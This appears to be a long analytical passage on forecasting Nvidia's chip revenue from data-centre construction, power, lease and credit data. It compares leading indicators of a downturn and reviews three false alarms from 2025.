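When asked to rank the bottlenecks, Huang declined to pick one and said, "Our entire supply chain is challenged." SiliconANGLE reports that he expected the limits to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028.

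Nvidia raised the forecast in November and projected sales of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending in January (Oreskovic, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, 2026). On 1 December its finance chief, Colette Kress, put revenue growth in fiscal 2028 at about 75%, on a higher base than in August, and said that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026). If sales in the January quarter match the forecast, fiscal 2028 revenue would be about $740 billion, compared with the $690 billion to $700 billion implied in August.

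Nvidia earns more from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin than from a gigawatt of Blackwell, so its revenue can grow 75% with much less growth in data-centre capacity. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the October quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). If it makes up 50% to 80% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in fiscal 2028, the company would equip about 19 to 22 GW, up roughly 30 to 50% from about 15 GW this year. JLL's count of capacity under construction in North America nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, so new data-centre capacity could plausibly grow faster in 2027 than the capacity Nvidia equips.

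The customers' forecasts deserve some scepticism. Buyers who expect to receive fewer chips than they order have a reason to ask for more than they need, just as developers file several grid requests for one site. Some customers may also have forecast purchases without having buildings to put the chips in. Nvidia benefits when investors believe that only supply limits its sales, although its revenue has been beating its own forecasts.

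Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers suggest that it believes the forecasts. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the results it published in August, as Gerut reported, and had reached $390 billion by 25 October. Part of the August increase came from higher memory prices. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72 to 73% next year, so $740 billion of sales would cost it about $200 billion to produce. Much of the $390 billion is therefore probably for chips it will sell after fiscal 2028.

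### Forecasts in which buildings run short

Other forecasters think chip supply will grow faster than data-centre capacity. According to *AI Data Center Demand Outstrips Supply Despite Record Hyperscaler Spending*, the investment bank Jefferies calculated from expected chip volumes that AI data centres could need about 30 GW in 2026, including nearly 19 GW in North America. Jefferies did not think the industry could deliver that much, because developers were short of construction workers, transformers, cooling equipment and backup generators.

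Jefferies put 2025 demand at 21.1 GW, about 12 GW more than the 8.9 GW of capacity that opened. Chips in storage can't account for most of that deficit. At a PUE of 1.3, 12 GW of facility power would support about $230 billion of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $51 billion a quarter in late 2025, so customers would have had to store more than a year's worth of its output.

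The 21.1 GW must therefore include a lot of capacity that companies wanted but had bought no chips for, and perhaps space for ordinary computing. Some of the deficit may also be capacity that opened but that Jefferies didn't count, since JLL found slightly more in North America alone. Judging by these figures, companies wanted more buildings than they got in 2025, which fits Nadella's complaint, but we can't tell from them how many more chips would have been sold if the buildings had been there.

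BloombergNEF's chip-sales scenario, based on a forecast from its sister research group Bloomberg Intelligence, implies 325 GW of new data-centre capacity worldwide by 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. BloombergNEF's forecast of US construction is 63 GW lower, which it attributes to energy constraints. It doubts that developers have announced enough credible on-site gas plants to close the gap unless the grid connects data centres much faster.

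BloombergNEF presents the chip scenario as an upper bound. The gap could close through faster replacement or more chips going abroad. It could also close if companies buy fewer chips than the forecast assumes, or if developers build data centres and power plants at unprecedented speed.

If companies buy fewer chips, the chip forecast is too high and the building forecast is the better guide. If owners replace chips faster or install them abroad, the chip forecast could be right, and a forecaster who relied on US construction would underestimate sales. A forecaster can't tell from the 63 GW gap alone which of these will happen.

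### How both sides can be right

Different timescales explain much of the disagreement. TSMC's low investment in 2023 and 2024 limits how many chips it can make in 2026 and 2027, and Wei hopes the shortage will ease in 2028 and 2029, when new factories open. Power takes longer to add. By BloombergNEF's own figures, companies other than the hyperscalers take an average of 8.4 years to develop a data centre. A chip shortage could therefore come before a data-centre shortage, and the whole 63 GW gap could open after 2028 without contradicting anything Wei or Nvidia has said.

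Construction sites give a fairly good picture of the data-centre capacity that will be added in 2027, but chip supply will probably matter more to sales that year. Capacity may become the binding constraint around 2029 or 2030, but few of the sites that will open then are under construction yet, so a count of sites is less useful for those years. A forecaster of Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2028 should start from chip supply and use the count to check whether there will be enough capacity for the chips.

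Companies can also face different shortages at the same time. Suppose company A has 3 GW of chips and 2 GW of powered space, while company B has 2 GW of chips and 3 GW of powered space. Together they have 5 GW of each, but they can run only 4 GW of chips because A is short of power and B is short of chips. If A could rent B's spare gigawatt, they could run all 5 GW. Colocation and cloud companies arrange such deals, but a building designed for one type of rack may not suit another, and contracts take time.

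Total power capacity and total chip supply each set an upper limit on the chips that companies can run, and actual deployment will usually be somewhat lower. A forecast based on the smaller of the two national totals will therefore tend to be a little too high, and the error will be largest when the totals are close together.

### New chips in old buildings

Chips that replace older ones at an existing data centre bring Nvidia as much revenue as any others, but the site gains no new roof, chillers or grid connection for a capacity tracker to find.

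NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of its systems at a campus planned for Portsmouth, Ohio, could mean about 1.5 million GPUs and $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. If the owner replaced all the systems every five years (an assumption for illustration) and prices stayed the same, the site would bring Nvidia $600 billion to $800 billion over 20 years. A forecast based on new capacity would include only the first generation, a quarter of that revenue.

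Whether owners replace chips early depends on whether they are short of power or short of chips. A gigawatt of Rubin chips has about 3.6 to 5 times the computing capacity of a gigawatt of H100s, so an owner who can't get more power gains a lot by replacing its H100s. If chips are scarce instead, the owner does better to put each new one in an empty rack and keep the old one running.

Owners seem to have kept their old chips so far instead of replacing them. Chiam and colleagues found in March 2026 that rental prices were still rising even for Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. Companies also owned few AI chips before 2023, so replacements were probably a small part of sales.

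Replacement will become more important as the number of installed chips grows. At its October 2026 pace, Nvidia equips about 16 GW a year. If those chips last five years, owners will have 16 GW of replacements to buy in about 2031, even if nobody builds another data centre. A long-range forecast therefore needs an extra term:

Chips sold (in GW) = new capacity + capacity where owners replace old chips

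Some buildings will be unsuitable for refitting, because a hall designed for ordinary racks may lack the cooling for a rack that uses ten times as much power. The new campuses should be easier to refit, since developers are designing them for dense AI equipment.

### Chips in places that trackers can't see well

BloombergNEF's chip scenario puts 118 GW, or 36% of the new capacity, outside the United States, and most construction trackers have less data on sites there than on American ones. Nvidia's neocloud partners include companies in Armenia, India, Malaysia and Australia, and one that serves several African countries. Huang argued in August that a government can give land and power directly to a regional cloud company in ways it never would to a foreign hyperscaler. Such projects may leave fewer public filings than American sites do.

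A forecaster can scale up the US count to estimate the world total, but only if the US share stays the same. For chips going abroad to account for the whole 63 GW gap, the US share of new capacity in BloombergNEF's scenario would have to fall from 64% to 44%. World chip sales would then match the chip forecast, but a forecaster relying on the US construction count would estimate them to be much lower.

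### Chips bought early or stored

Stored chips affect the forecast differently depending on who is storing them. Microsoft had already paid for the chips that Nadella couldn't plug in, so Nvidia's revenue came before the buildings were ready. A forecaster who assumes those buildings will need new chips when they open will count the same sales twice. This error is hard to correct because buyers rarely disclose how many chips they have in storage.

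Nvidia also had roughly 700,000 unsold H200s, a Hopper chip, in stock at the end of 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. They would need about 1 GW of IT power. Nvidia probably intended them for Chinese customers and was waiting for permission to export them. The chips had already been made, and neither buildings nor money was the obvious obstacle, so the three-constraint model doesn't cover this case. Forecasts for some countries need to include export permission as a fourth constraint.

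Nvidia's accounts give some warning when unsold chips build up. In January 2026 it held $8.8 billion of finished products, valued at cost, which would sell for about $33 billion at its usual margin. That was less than two months of sales at the time, so it does not suggest a large build-up.

### When the chip maker reserves the building

Data-centre construction is useful evidence about chip sales partly because the people who decide to build don't sell the chips. Nvidia has made the two groups less separate. In August 2026 it announced that it was securing 4.25 GW of capacity at the Portsmouth campus, which SB Energy is developing. OpenAI will be the tenant, and only Nvidia's systems may go into the space. Nvidia can extend the arrangement to another 3.75 GW.

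Nvidia will guarantee part of OpenAI's lease and power payments for 20 years. The guarantee takes effect in phases as the buildings open between 2028 and 2030. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), Nvidia's guarantees to its partners could cost it at most $118 billion, of which up to $105 billion relates to construction for OpenAI. Nvidia had paid nothing under these guarantees as of October 25.

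Nvidia's stated reason is that the leading AI companies are growing faster than their credit. Landlords and lenders want long contracts from tenants with strong finances, and a young company may not qualify even if it has plenty of customers. In the model, the tightest limit on chip sales to these buyers is what they can pay for, and Nvidia is raising that limit.

Nvidia also backs neoclouds financially. Gerut describes deals in which it promises to pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity, which reassures the banks, and in return takes a cut of the rental income above that level. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* called Nvidia "something of a central bank" for the firms that buy its chips.

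Some neoclouds may soon need more of this help. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post from late October, that shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN had fallen 15 to 20% in a week and that yields on CoreWeave's bonds had passed 15%. A company that has to pay that much to borrow may be unable to buy chips even when they are available and it has a building ready for them.

At a site like Portsmouth, a forecaster knows the supplier and the approximate opening dates, and the 1.5 million GPUs work out at about 350,000 per gigawatt, within the range calculated earlier for Rubin. But the construction is not independent evidence that customers want Nvidia's chips, because it partly reflects Nvidia's own expectation of demand. This makes the construction count a weaker check on Nvidia's guidance.

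Averaging two forecasts can help much less when their errors are correlated. Suppose one revenue forecast is based on data-centre construction and another on Nvidia's guidance, and each has a typical error of 20%. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of about 14%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, because both forecasts depend on the same judgement about demand, the average has a typical error of about 19%.

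So far the problem affects only a minority of sites. Portsmouth's 4.25 GW, spread over three years, comes to about 1.4 GW a year, less than a tenth of what Nvidia is now equipping. Nvidia says most of its customers will keep finding their own sites. The neocloud deals are harder to judge, because Nvidia hasn't published how many gigawatts depend on its support. A careful forecaster would separate out the sites that Nvidia backs, count them as part of Nvidia's forecast, and check that forecast against the remaining sites.

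## Would a fall in chip demand show up in construction data first?

While chip sales are growing, a forecaster can do fairly well by assuming that they will keep growing. A leading indicator is most valuable when growth turns to decline, so construction data would be most useful if it fell before chip sales did. However, the most commonly quoted figure, total capacity under construction, would probably fall after them.

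### Why the total falls slowly

A developer who has built most of a data centre will usually finish it, even if the market has turned. Epoch AI puts the cost of the building, land and utility connections at $12 billion per gigawatt. Suppose a developer has spent $8 billion on a one-gigawatt site when the market slumps, and now expects the finished building to be worth only $6 billion. That is too little to justify starting the project, but finishing it is still worthwhile because it costs only another $4 billion. A developer who had spent only $1 billion on groundwork would need another $11 billion, and should stop.

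Leases also keep construction going. Gerut (2026), in *What AI bubble?*, cites a finding by the credit-rating agency Moody's that five big cloud companies had about $662 billion of commitments on data-centre leases that had not yet begun. A developer with a signed lease has a reason to finish the building even if the tenant loses enthusiasm for AI. In autumn 2026, because power for its New Mexico campus was late, Oracle tried to invoke a force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events are outside its control. People familiar with the loan told The Information that Oracle would still owe the rent.

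A chip buyer can react much faster. If its contract allows changes, it can postpone or cancel an order in days. (While chips are scarce, the seller can pass them to the next customer, so its revenue might not fall at first.)

The example below, which uses invented numbers, shows how far construction data can diverge from chip demand. Developers start 3 GW of data centres every quarter, and each takes six quarters to build. Then chip demand halves, and developers immediately halve their new starts.

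| Quarter after the fall | New starts | Under construction at end | Buildings finished | Chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0 GW | 18.0 GW | 3.0 GW | 3.0 GW |
| 1 | 1.5 GW | 16.5 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.5 GW |
| 2 | 1.5 GW | 15.0 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.5 GW |
| 4 | 1.5 GW | 12.0 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.5 GW |
| 6 | 1.5 GW | 9.0 GW | 3.0 GW | 1.5 GW |
| 7 | 1.5 GW | 9.0 GW | 1.5 GW | 1.5 GW |

Chip purchases halve at once, but the total under construction falls by only 8% in the first quarter and 17% by the end of the second. The number of buildings finished doesn't change until the seventh quarter. Real developers would probably react more slowly, which would delay the fall in the total further.

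CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2025* (2025) reports that capacity under construction fell by 17% in the first half of 2025, from 6,350 MW to 5,242.5 MW. Nvidia's revenue rose in both of the quarters that covered most of that period, so a forecaster can't tell a collapse in chip demand from an ordinary fluctuation by the size of a fall in construction alone.

### Where a fall could appear earlier

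Developers buy land, sign tenants and then break ground, and a slowdown at any of these steps could give more warning than construction data. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data centre. A company that had lost confidence in AI would presumably stop buying land before it abandoned a half-built campus.

These early decisions are also the cheapest to make and reverse, so the data on them includes many changes that have little to do with chips. Leasing is one example. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, call pre-leasing, in which a tenant rents a data centre before it is finished, "one of the best leading indicators" of capacity growth and capital spending. But a few companies sign most of the leases. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft alone accounted for more than 60% of newly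 leased capacity in the market for ready-to-use data centres from early 2023 to mid-2024, so a change of strategy at one company could look like a change in the whole market.

Tenants also sign letters of intent, which reserve a site without obliging them to rent it. A company can sign letters for far more space than it needs and drop them later at little cost, much as developers do with requests for grid connections.

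Cancelled projects are another noisy measure. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported in late November that companies had halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that is about 1.7 GW, or about 5 GW if the figure covers only buildings and land. Wood Mackenzie had counted 331 GW of disclosed US projects earlier in the year, so the cancellations are less than 2% of that total.

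Many developers cancel projects because residents or officials oppose them, and these cancellations are weak evidence about demand for chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that lawmakers in at least 12 states had filed bills to freeze data-centre construction by April 2026. Maine's governor vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, but the state had less than 5 MW planned. Knuhtsen and colleagues also argue that most cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement, so they were unlikely to need chips soon.

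Construction starts are better evidence because breaking ground is expensive, but the counts are published late. BloombergNEF released its figures for the third quarter of 2025 about six months after the quarter ended, and CBRE takes about two months to publish a half-year total. Nvidia published its October 2026 results 23 days after the quarter closed. If construction starts and chip sales fell in the same month, the fall would probably appear first in Nvidia's accounts.

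Weekly satellite checks such as SynMax's avoid most of this delay, at least for paying customers. A drop in newly cleared land that lasts several months across hundreds of sites is probably the earliest construction signal a forecaster could take seriously.

### Three false alarms

On 21 February 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of data-centre capacity. They had learned from suppliers that Microsoft had also let agreements for more than a gigawatt on larger sites expire. They initially thought Microsoft might have more capacity than it needed, but stressed that this was only their interpretation (Vlastelica and Purnell 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). Shares in Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy, which sell electrical equipment, fell.

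By the following Monday, the same analysts were instead emphasising that OpenAI was moving to other partners, such as Oracle, and that the effect on demand for rented data centres was "net neutral". Microsoft repeated its plan to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure that fiscal year.

In March, TD Cowen raised its total to 2 GW of projects that Microsoft had abandoned in the US and Europe over six months, and again blamed oversupply. *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* (Babu and Lamba, 2025) reports that, in the same note, the analysts found Google taking over some of the capacity abroad and Meta some of it in the US. Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, had called the February cancellations "business as usual" and pointed out that many of the leases were never signed, according to DCD (2025).

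Klein was right about the leases but underestimated the change at Microsoft. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) explained in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* that the 2 GW consisted of non-binding letters of intent, and that Microsoft still had about 5 GW under binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. More seriously, Microsoft had frozen 1.5 GW of the data centres it was building for itself, due in 2025 and 2026, although these sites had power and permits. Photographs showed some groundwork continuing but no new shells, and stopping costs least at that stage.

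By November 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Microsoft's pause had cut more than 3.5 GW from the capacity it would otherwise have built by 2028. Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon had taken over many of the sites Microsoft had given up. Microsoft was short of space, so it had returned to the market and was renting GPUs from neoclouds.

Construction and leasing data showed the pause early. SemiAnalysis says it told clients on 17 December 2024 that Microsoft was withdrawing from leases, two months before TD Cowen's note. But the data showed a change in who was buying chips, which many readers mistook for a fall in total demand. A forecaster who treated the 3.5 GW as lost demand would have subtracted nearly $90 billion from Nvidia's future revenue, at $25 billion per gigawatt. It is better to track the site than the tenant, and to reduce the forecast only if nobody else takes the space.

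The second alarm came when BloombergNEF reported that construction starts fell 16% in the third quarter of 2025, a drop it attributed to late reporting. Its industry contacts had given no sign of a slowdown, and the 3.8 GW started that quarter was still 58% above the quarterly average for the decade so far. If late reporting explains the whole drop, the revised figure should reach about 4.5 GW, the previous quarter's level. BloombergNEF identified the revision as the figure to watch.

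The third warning came from CBRE, which counted 5,994.4 MW under construction in its eight main markets at the end of 2025, down from 6,350.1 MW a year earlier. It was the first annual fall since 2020, and CIO Dive reported that the building boom "showed signs of a slowdown for the first time in six years". But the whole fall happened in the first half of the year. The total rose by 14% between June and December, so the news of a slowdown came out after the recovery had begun.

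CBRE attributed the fall in construction to delays with permits, zoning and power, and its other figures support this. Vacancy had dropped to a record low of 1.4%, and rents for mid-sized spaces had risen by 6.5%. Weaker tenant demand should have raised vacancy and lowered rents. CBRE also expected no new construction record in 2026, but by June the total under construction had reached 7,481 MW, 18% above the 2024 peak.

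Chip revenue kept rising after all three alarms, as Nvidia's accounts show.

| Alarm | What fell | Nvidia's revenue in the nearest quarter | Three quarters later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's leases, February–March 2025 | 2 GW of planned projects | $44.1 billion | $68.1 billion | +54% |
| BloombergNEF's starts, third quarter of 2025 | 16% in a quarter | $57.0 billion | $96.2 billion | +69% |
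| CBRE's total, end of 2025 | 6% in a year | $68.1 billion | $115.8 billion | +70% |

Demand could have dipped without showing up in the table. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill for much of this time, so some customers could have wanted fewer chips without affecting its revenue.

### Building on after demand has weakened

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake of treating continued construction as a sign of healthy demand. In the invented example above, developers finish 3 GW of buildings a quarter for a year and a half after chip purchases have halved. Anyone estimating chip sales from finished buildings would get twice the true figure during that period. By the end, 9 GW of finished space would be empty, enough for another six quarters of chip purchases at the reduced rate. Chip sales could then recover for a while with hardly any new construction, and the same method would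 underestimate them.

S&P Global says this could happen if companies adopt AI more slowly than expected, if more efficient chips and software need less power, or if AI companies come to want smaller data centres near cities, leaving big remote campuses without users. It doubts that efficiency would leave many buildings empty, because it expects faster and better AI services to attract more use. It thinks the risk of overbuilding will grow between 2027 and 2030, but only in some places.

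S&P Global also argues that the industry can correct an excess quickly by starting fewer projects, since construction takes only 12 to 14 months. This is true of new projects but not of those already under way. JLL reported 66 GW under construction in North America in mid-2026, three to four times the capacity that Nvidia now equips worldwide in a year, though some of those campuses will open in stages over several years. If chip demand stalled, the count of construction sites could still suggest growth for a year or more.

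Developers are building little of this capacity without a tenant. CBRE found that tenants had leased more than 80% of the capacity under construction in its main markets by mid-2026. The tenants are more likely to be the ones speculating, because a neocloud can sign a lease for customers it only expects to find. BloombergNEF notes that hyperscalers mostly sign five-year contracts with neoclouds, much shorter than the life of the data centres. If the hyperscalers didn't renew, the neoclouds would have to find other users.

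The most common comparison is with the telecoms boom of about 2000. Parekh puts peak investment in internet and telecoms at 1.1% of US GDP, compared with 3.6% for AI. That suggests a slump in AI building could do more damage, but it doesn't show whether construction would fall before or after equipment sales. Finding out which fell first after the telecoms boom would require quarterly records of cable-laying and equipment orders.

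### Other early signs

Cloud companies publish their capital-spending plans every quarter. In February 2025 Microsoft's plan was a better guide to chip demand than its leases, because it kept spending while it paused building projects. But the plans cover buildings as well as chips, rarely extend beyond a year and can change quickly. For 2027, Morgan Stanley expects six big cloud companies to spend about $1.4 trillion, while the consensus is $1 trillion to $1.1 trillion, according to 高 in *9月AI债发行突然“踩刹车”*.

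Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are also public and say more about chips in particular. They have grown much faster than its revenue.

| End of quarter | Commitments to suppliers | Quarterly revenue | Commitments ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $57.0 billion | 0.9 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $68.1 billion | 1.4 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $96.2 billion | 2.9 |
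| October 2026 | $390 billion | $115.8 billion | 3.4 |

Nvidia's commitments rest largely on customers' forecasts, so if its customers are wrong, Nvidia could be too. They are also hard to reverse, so they would probably still be high when sales began to drop. Much of the July total was apparently for memory, since Tom's Hardware reported $160 billion in memory commitments alone (*Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*).

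Investment in chip and memory factories gives early warning of a rise in supply but would be little help in spotting a fall in demand, because chip makers, like data-centre developers, tend to finish what they have started building.

Contracted cloud revenue is the value of services that customers have agreed to buy but haven't yet received. Cloud companies report it quarterly as "remaining performance obligations", and it can cover several years of future services. Much of it depends on very few customers. Microsoft had $678 billion under contract in 2026, and OpenAI accounted for about $220 billion of the roughly $310 billion added that year. The total would keep rising as long as new contracts exceeded the services delivered, even if new contracts were shrinking, so the value of new contracts each quarter is a better warning of falling demand.

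SemiAnalysis forecasts the cloud companies' contracts from its data-centre records. Knuhtsen and colleagues say the method correctly predicted about $35 billion of new contracts by the first quarter of 2026. If the method is reliable, construction data can help predict these contracts. But the forecast depends on the same sites as the capacity count, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

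Chip rental prices could fall within weeks of a drop in demand, because a customer renting GPUs by the hour can stop at any time. But these prices cover a small part of the market, since the largest users own their chips or have long contracts. Prices for a given chip also tend to fall as faster ones arrive, so a fall in H100 rents alone is weak evidence of falling demand. A fall in rents for every generation at once would be much stronger evidence. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis found that rents were rising even for old chips.

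Lenders may also notice trouble early, and they have become more cautious. Sales of AI-related bonds fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September. Morgan Stanley called this a pause and attributed it to heavy borrowing earlier in the year, higher interest rates and political resistance to data centres. The Information reported that all four high-yield data-centre bond issues since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of the previous ten. In mid-October, Mills (2026) wrote in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* that Wall Street appeared to be reaching its limit on AI.

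So far the strain has made borrowing more expensive but has not stopped construction. No major deal had been withdrawn by October, and large technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of that month. Cawley (2026), in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*, reported in late November that vacancies were still shrinking worldwide. Vacancies can lag a fall in chip demand, though, because a tenant that has stopped buying chips still occupies the space it rents.

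The table compares these signs. The lead times are rough judgements, because nobody has been able to measure them in a downturn.

| Sign | Likely warning before chip revenue falls | Who can see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rental prices | Several months | Partly public | Small part of the market |
| Bond yields and lending terms | Several months to a year | Mostly public | Also respond to interest rates |
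| Lease signings | Up to a year | Mostly sold | A few tenants dominate |
| Construction starts | Months, or none | Mostly sold | Late reporting |
| Capital-spending plans | Up to two quarters | Free | Include buildings |
| New cloud contracts | Up to a year | Free | A few customers dominate |
| Nvidia's supplier commitments | Little or none | Free | Reflect Nvidia's own expectations |
| Total under construction | None | Free summaries | Falls slowly |

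### Which would move first

The order would depend on what caused the fall. If businesses and consumers spent less on AI, rental prices would probably fall first, because users can cut back on rented chips before anyone changes a construction plan. If lenders withdrew, bond yields would rise first, and weaker developers and neoclouds would then cancel projects and chip orders.

A fall in chip purchases would probably show up in construction data first only if the problem started with construction itself, for example if governments blocked new sites or utilities couldn't supply them with power. Companies would then buy fewer chips because they had nowhere to put them, even if they wanted as many as before.

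Combining several signs helps mainly by weeding out false alarms. Suppose a downturn begins in 5% of half-years. Any one sign gives an alarm in 80% of the half-years when a downturn begins, but also in 30% of the others. (These numbers are invented, though 30% doesn't seem unfair after 2025.) The chance that an alarm is real is:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 12%

Two independent alarms together raise the chance to 27%, and three raise it to 50%. In practice, the signs aren't independent. Cloud companies' plans, Nvidia's commitments and new leases all reflect the same expectations about AI, so three alarms from that group might be little stronger evidence than one. A better combination would be one sign from users, such as rental prices, one from lenders, such as bond yields, and one from builders, such as newly cleared land.

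No one can estimate the real percentages yet, because the current boom has not included a full downturn. Nvidia's revenue rose in every quarter from early 2025 to October 2026, so every warning of a fall in that period was false, and nobody knows which signs would have predicted a real one.

The tightening of credit in autumn 2026 may provide a first test. If it reduces construction, satellite images could show fewer newly cleared sites in early 2027, while CBRE would probably not publish its count for the first half of the year until late August. By then Nvidia should have published at least two more sets of quarterly results.
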